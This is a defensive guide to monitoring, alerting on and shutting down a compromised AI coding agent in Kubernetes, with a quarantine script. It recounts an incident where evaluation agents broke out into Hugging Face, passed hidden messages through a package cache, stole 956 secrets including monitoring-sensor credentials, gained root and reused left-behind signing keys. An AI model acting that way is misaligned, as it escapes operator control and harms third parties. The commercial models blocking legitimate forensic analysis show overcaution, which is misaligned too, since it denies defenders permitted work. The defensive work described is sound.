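The pod has no token for the Kubernetes API, so a single request under the checkout agent's account, even one that RBAC refuses, means something has gone wrong. An attacker might also use another account's token from inside the pod, so the alert should cover requests from the pod's address as well as those under the agent's account. For agents that do use the API, Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, suggests watching for listings of Secrets, requests for new service account tokens and checks of what an account is allowed to do.

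An alert on refused connections needs a threshold, because some refusals are harmless. A build tool that checks for updates may try the same blocked address dozens of times, so the alert should count different destinations, not attempts. Ten different addresses or ports within five minutes is a reasonable starting point, and the team can adjust it after watching normal builds for a few weeks.

A decoy credential gives an even clearer signal. The shop could leave a fake cloud key in the agent's workspace and raise an alert when anyone uses it. Reading the key isn't suspicious, since an agent searching the project for an error message will open that file too. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind to its research environment.

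### Why ordinary alerts misfire

Security teams usually look for behaviour that is rare on a server, but much of it is routine for a coding agent. CNCF says a runtime sensor should detect events such as a shell in a container, unexpected reads of secrets and outbound connections. The checkout agent starts a shell for nearly every step. It also downloads packages, runs newly created programs and fails repeatedly, because its job is to try things until the test passes.

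Elastic recommends alerting on outcomes and lists four that should stay on even for an approved coding assistant:

- a service starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder
- a process collects credentials from environment variables or files
- somebody uses those credentials, for example to read Secrets
- a new program or an AI tool contacts an unusual address

Elastic would filter out noise, such as repeated package installations, based on the program that started them and the machine they ran on. The last two outcomes suit the checkout agent well. The first would fire constantly in the agent's pod, so the shop should apply it to the live checkout service, which has no reason to start a shell. The second is also noisy, because test suites read environment variables all the time.

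Elastic also describes signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating a command that already worked or following a skilled step with a malformed one. These signs can help an investigator, but they can't distinguish a hijacked coding agent from one working normally, because both do these things.

Docker argues for detecting suspicious sequences of actions. One package request is normal, but probing the package service, finding a credential and using it on another system is not. Elastic considers sequence detection useful but easier to evade than detection of single outcomes. For an agent as confined as this one, detecting single outcomes is enough, because nearly everything outside its task is refused and logged. An agent with broad access also needs sequence detection, which Docker admits costs money and produces false alarms.

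### The alerts of June and July 2026

Detection systems did produce signals during the intrusion in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own record runs as follows:

| Date (UTC) | Signal at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to see which answer | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
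| 4 to 5 July | The package cache failed, and monitoring raised an alert | Staff took the cache offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | None | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about unusual identity-related API calls | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |

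The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Responders found that agents were using the package cache to exchange messages and as a route into the network. Yet OpenAI says that when the cache failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detection didn't recognize the significance of those messages. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

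On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first step to stop the runs. In that time agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. They also gained root access to a node.

Hugging Face also had signals of its intrusion. According to its disclosure, an AI system that correlates security data flagged the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security layers raised signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Safe Security's *The Suspect Is New. The Doors Are Not* reports that the system combined them correctly but treated the result as routine. The accounts differ on whether the signals were correlated, but the two outside ones agree that no alert got the priority it deserved. Hugging Face's remedy is consistent with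 this. The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday, and a severe alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Reviewing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the campaign, which lasted about 108 hours, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Docker calculates that reviewing each action for thirty seconds would take 147 hours, and that reviewing only the clusters would take more than 52. By noze's daily figures, 7,677 actions took place on 11 July alone, and reviewing them at Docker's rate would take 64 hours.

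The calculation somewhat overstates what Hugging Face's staff faced at the time, because some of the actions took place on other companies' systems and the clusters didn't exist until afterwards. But even a tenth of that volume would be too much for a small team, so people have to review alerts instead of individual actions.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from evidence that could easily have been lost. It recovered the agent's own logs from an outside sandbox and matched them to its platform's logs, according to its account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the recorded traffic was encoded. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that a search with the decoding key found. After an intrusion, a team should therefore replace every credential the agent could have reached, not just those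 in the logs.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

Logs also have to go back far enough. OpenAI found that an agent first wrote a file to the package cache on 20 April, three months before the company connected its agents to the breach. Many teams keep detailed logs for only 30 days.

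### The stop procedure

The order below puts the fastest way to limit harm first and the irreversible step late.

1. Revoke the credentials. A copy taken elsewhere works even after the pod loses its network, so this comes before anything done to the pod. The checkout agent's important credentials are in the proxy, which can stop using them for this pod at once. The team should also cancel the repository token and the model key with their issuers, and tell the launcher not to renew them. Without the model key the agent's loop ends, but programs it has already started keep running.
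2. Cut the network. Changing the pod's `app` label takes it out of the policy that allows its connections, so only `default-deny` still applies. A new policy that denies everything would have no effect. The proxy should also close any connections that are already open.
3. Preserve the sandbox. Deleting the pod destroys its files, so the team first saves its output, its configuration and a copy of its disk.
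4. Delete it. The command has to delete the Sandbox object, since the controller would replace a pod deleted on its own. The launcher must not retry the task, because a new agent would read the same hostile text.
5. Check what persisted. This covers the branch and its pull request, instruction files, shared caches, the package mirror, and any account, token or permission the agent created.

If the alert suggests that code escaped to the node, the node needs replacing as well. OpenAI and Hugging Face rebuilt the nodes that the agents had compromised.

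On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found a signing key and token-forging code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the package cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting every account the earlier agents had created couldn't have prevented this, so a team also has to replace signing keys and clear shared storage.

The `emptyDir` volume in the checkout pod's settings is hard to copy from outside. Commands that copy files out usually run a program inside the container, which an attacker may have altered. A different kind of temporary volume also disappears with the pod, but many storage systems can take a snapshot of it first. It makes the pod a little slower to start:

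```yaml
volumes:
- name: work
  ephemeral:
    volumeClaimTemplate:
      spec:
        accessModes: ["ReadWriteOnce"]
        resources:
          requests:
            storage: 10Gi
```

The first three steps then fit in a short script:

```sh
# No "set -e" here: if one step fails, the next must still run.
POD=checkout-fix
revoke-agent-credentials "$POD"        # the shop's own tool
kubectl -n agents label pod "$POD" app=quarantined --overwrite
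mkdir -p "evidence/$POD"
kubectl -n agents get pod "$POD" -o yaml > "evidence/$POD/pod.yaml"
kubectl -n agents logs "$POD" --all-containers --timestamps \
  > "evidence/$POD/output.log"
kubectl -n agents create -f - <<EOF
apiVersion: snapshot.storage.k8s.io/v1
kind: VolumeSnapshot
metadata:
  name: $POD-evidence
spec:
  source:
    persistentVolumeClaimName: $POD-work
EOF
```

Before relying on the script, the team should check that its sandbox controller doesn't put the old label back. It should also restrict access to the evidence, which may contain secrets.

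### Which steps can be automatic

| Step | Automatic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Yes, if no other agent uses them | The team can issue new ones, so a false alarm costs one task |
| Cut the network | Yes | Restoring the label reverses it |
| Preserve the sandbox | Yes | It only adds a copy |
| Delete the sandbox | After the snapshot is complete and a person agrees | Nobody can undo it |
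| Check what persisted | Partly | A script can list changes, but a person has to judge them |

For the checkout agent, a false alarm wastes perhaps an hour of work, so either of its two alerts can trigger the first three steps without human approval. Suddenly stopping an agent that is halfway through changing a database's structure could cause an outage, so that agent needs a safe stopping point or an engineer who decides within minutes whether to stop it.

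OpenAI now expects staff paged about a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations when nobody answers the page. On 27 June, on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false. Thirty minutes is still long for an agent that holds powerful credentials, and a small company without night staff can't count on an answer in that time. It should let the automatic steps run first and review the alert in the morning.

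The stop script needs permission to change pods, so it should run outside the agents' namespace, under its own account, which no agent can use. The team can test the whole setup by using the decoy key from inside a harmless pod and timing how long the pod keeps its network connection.
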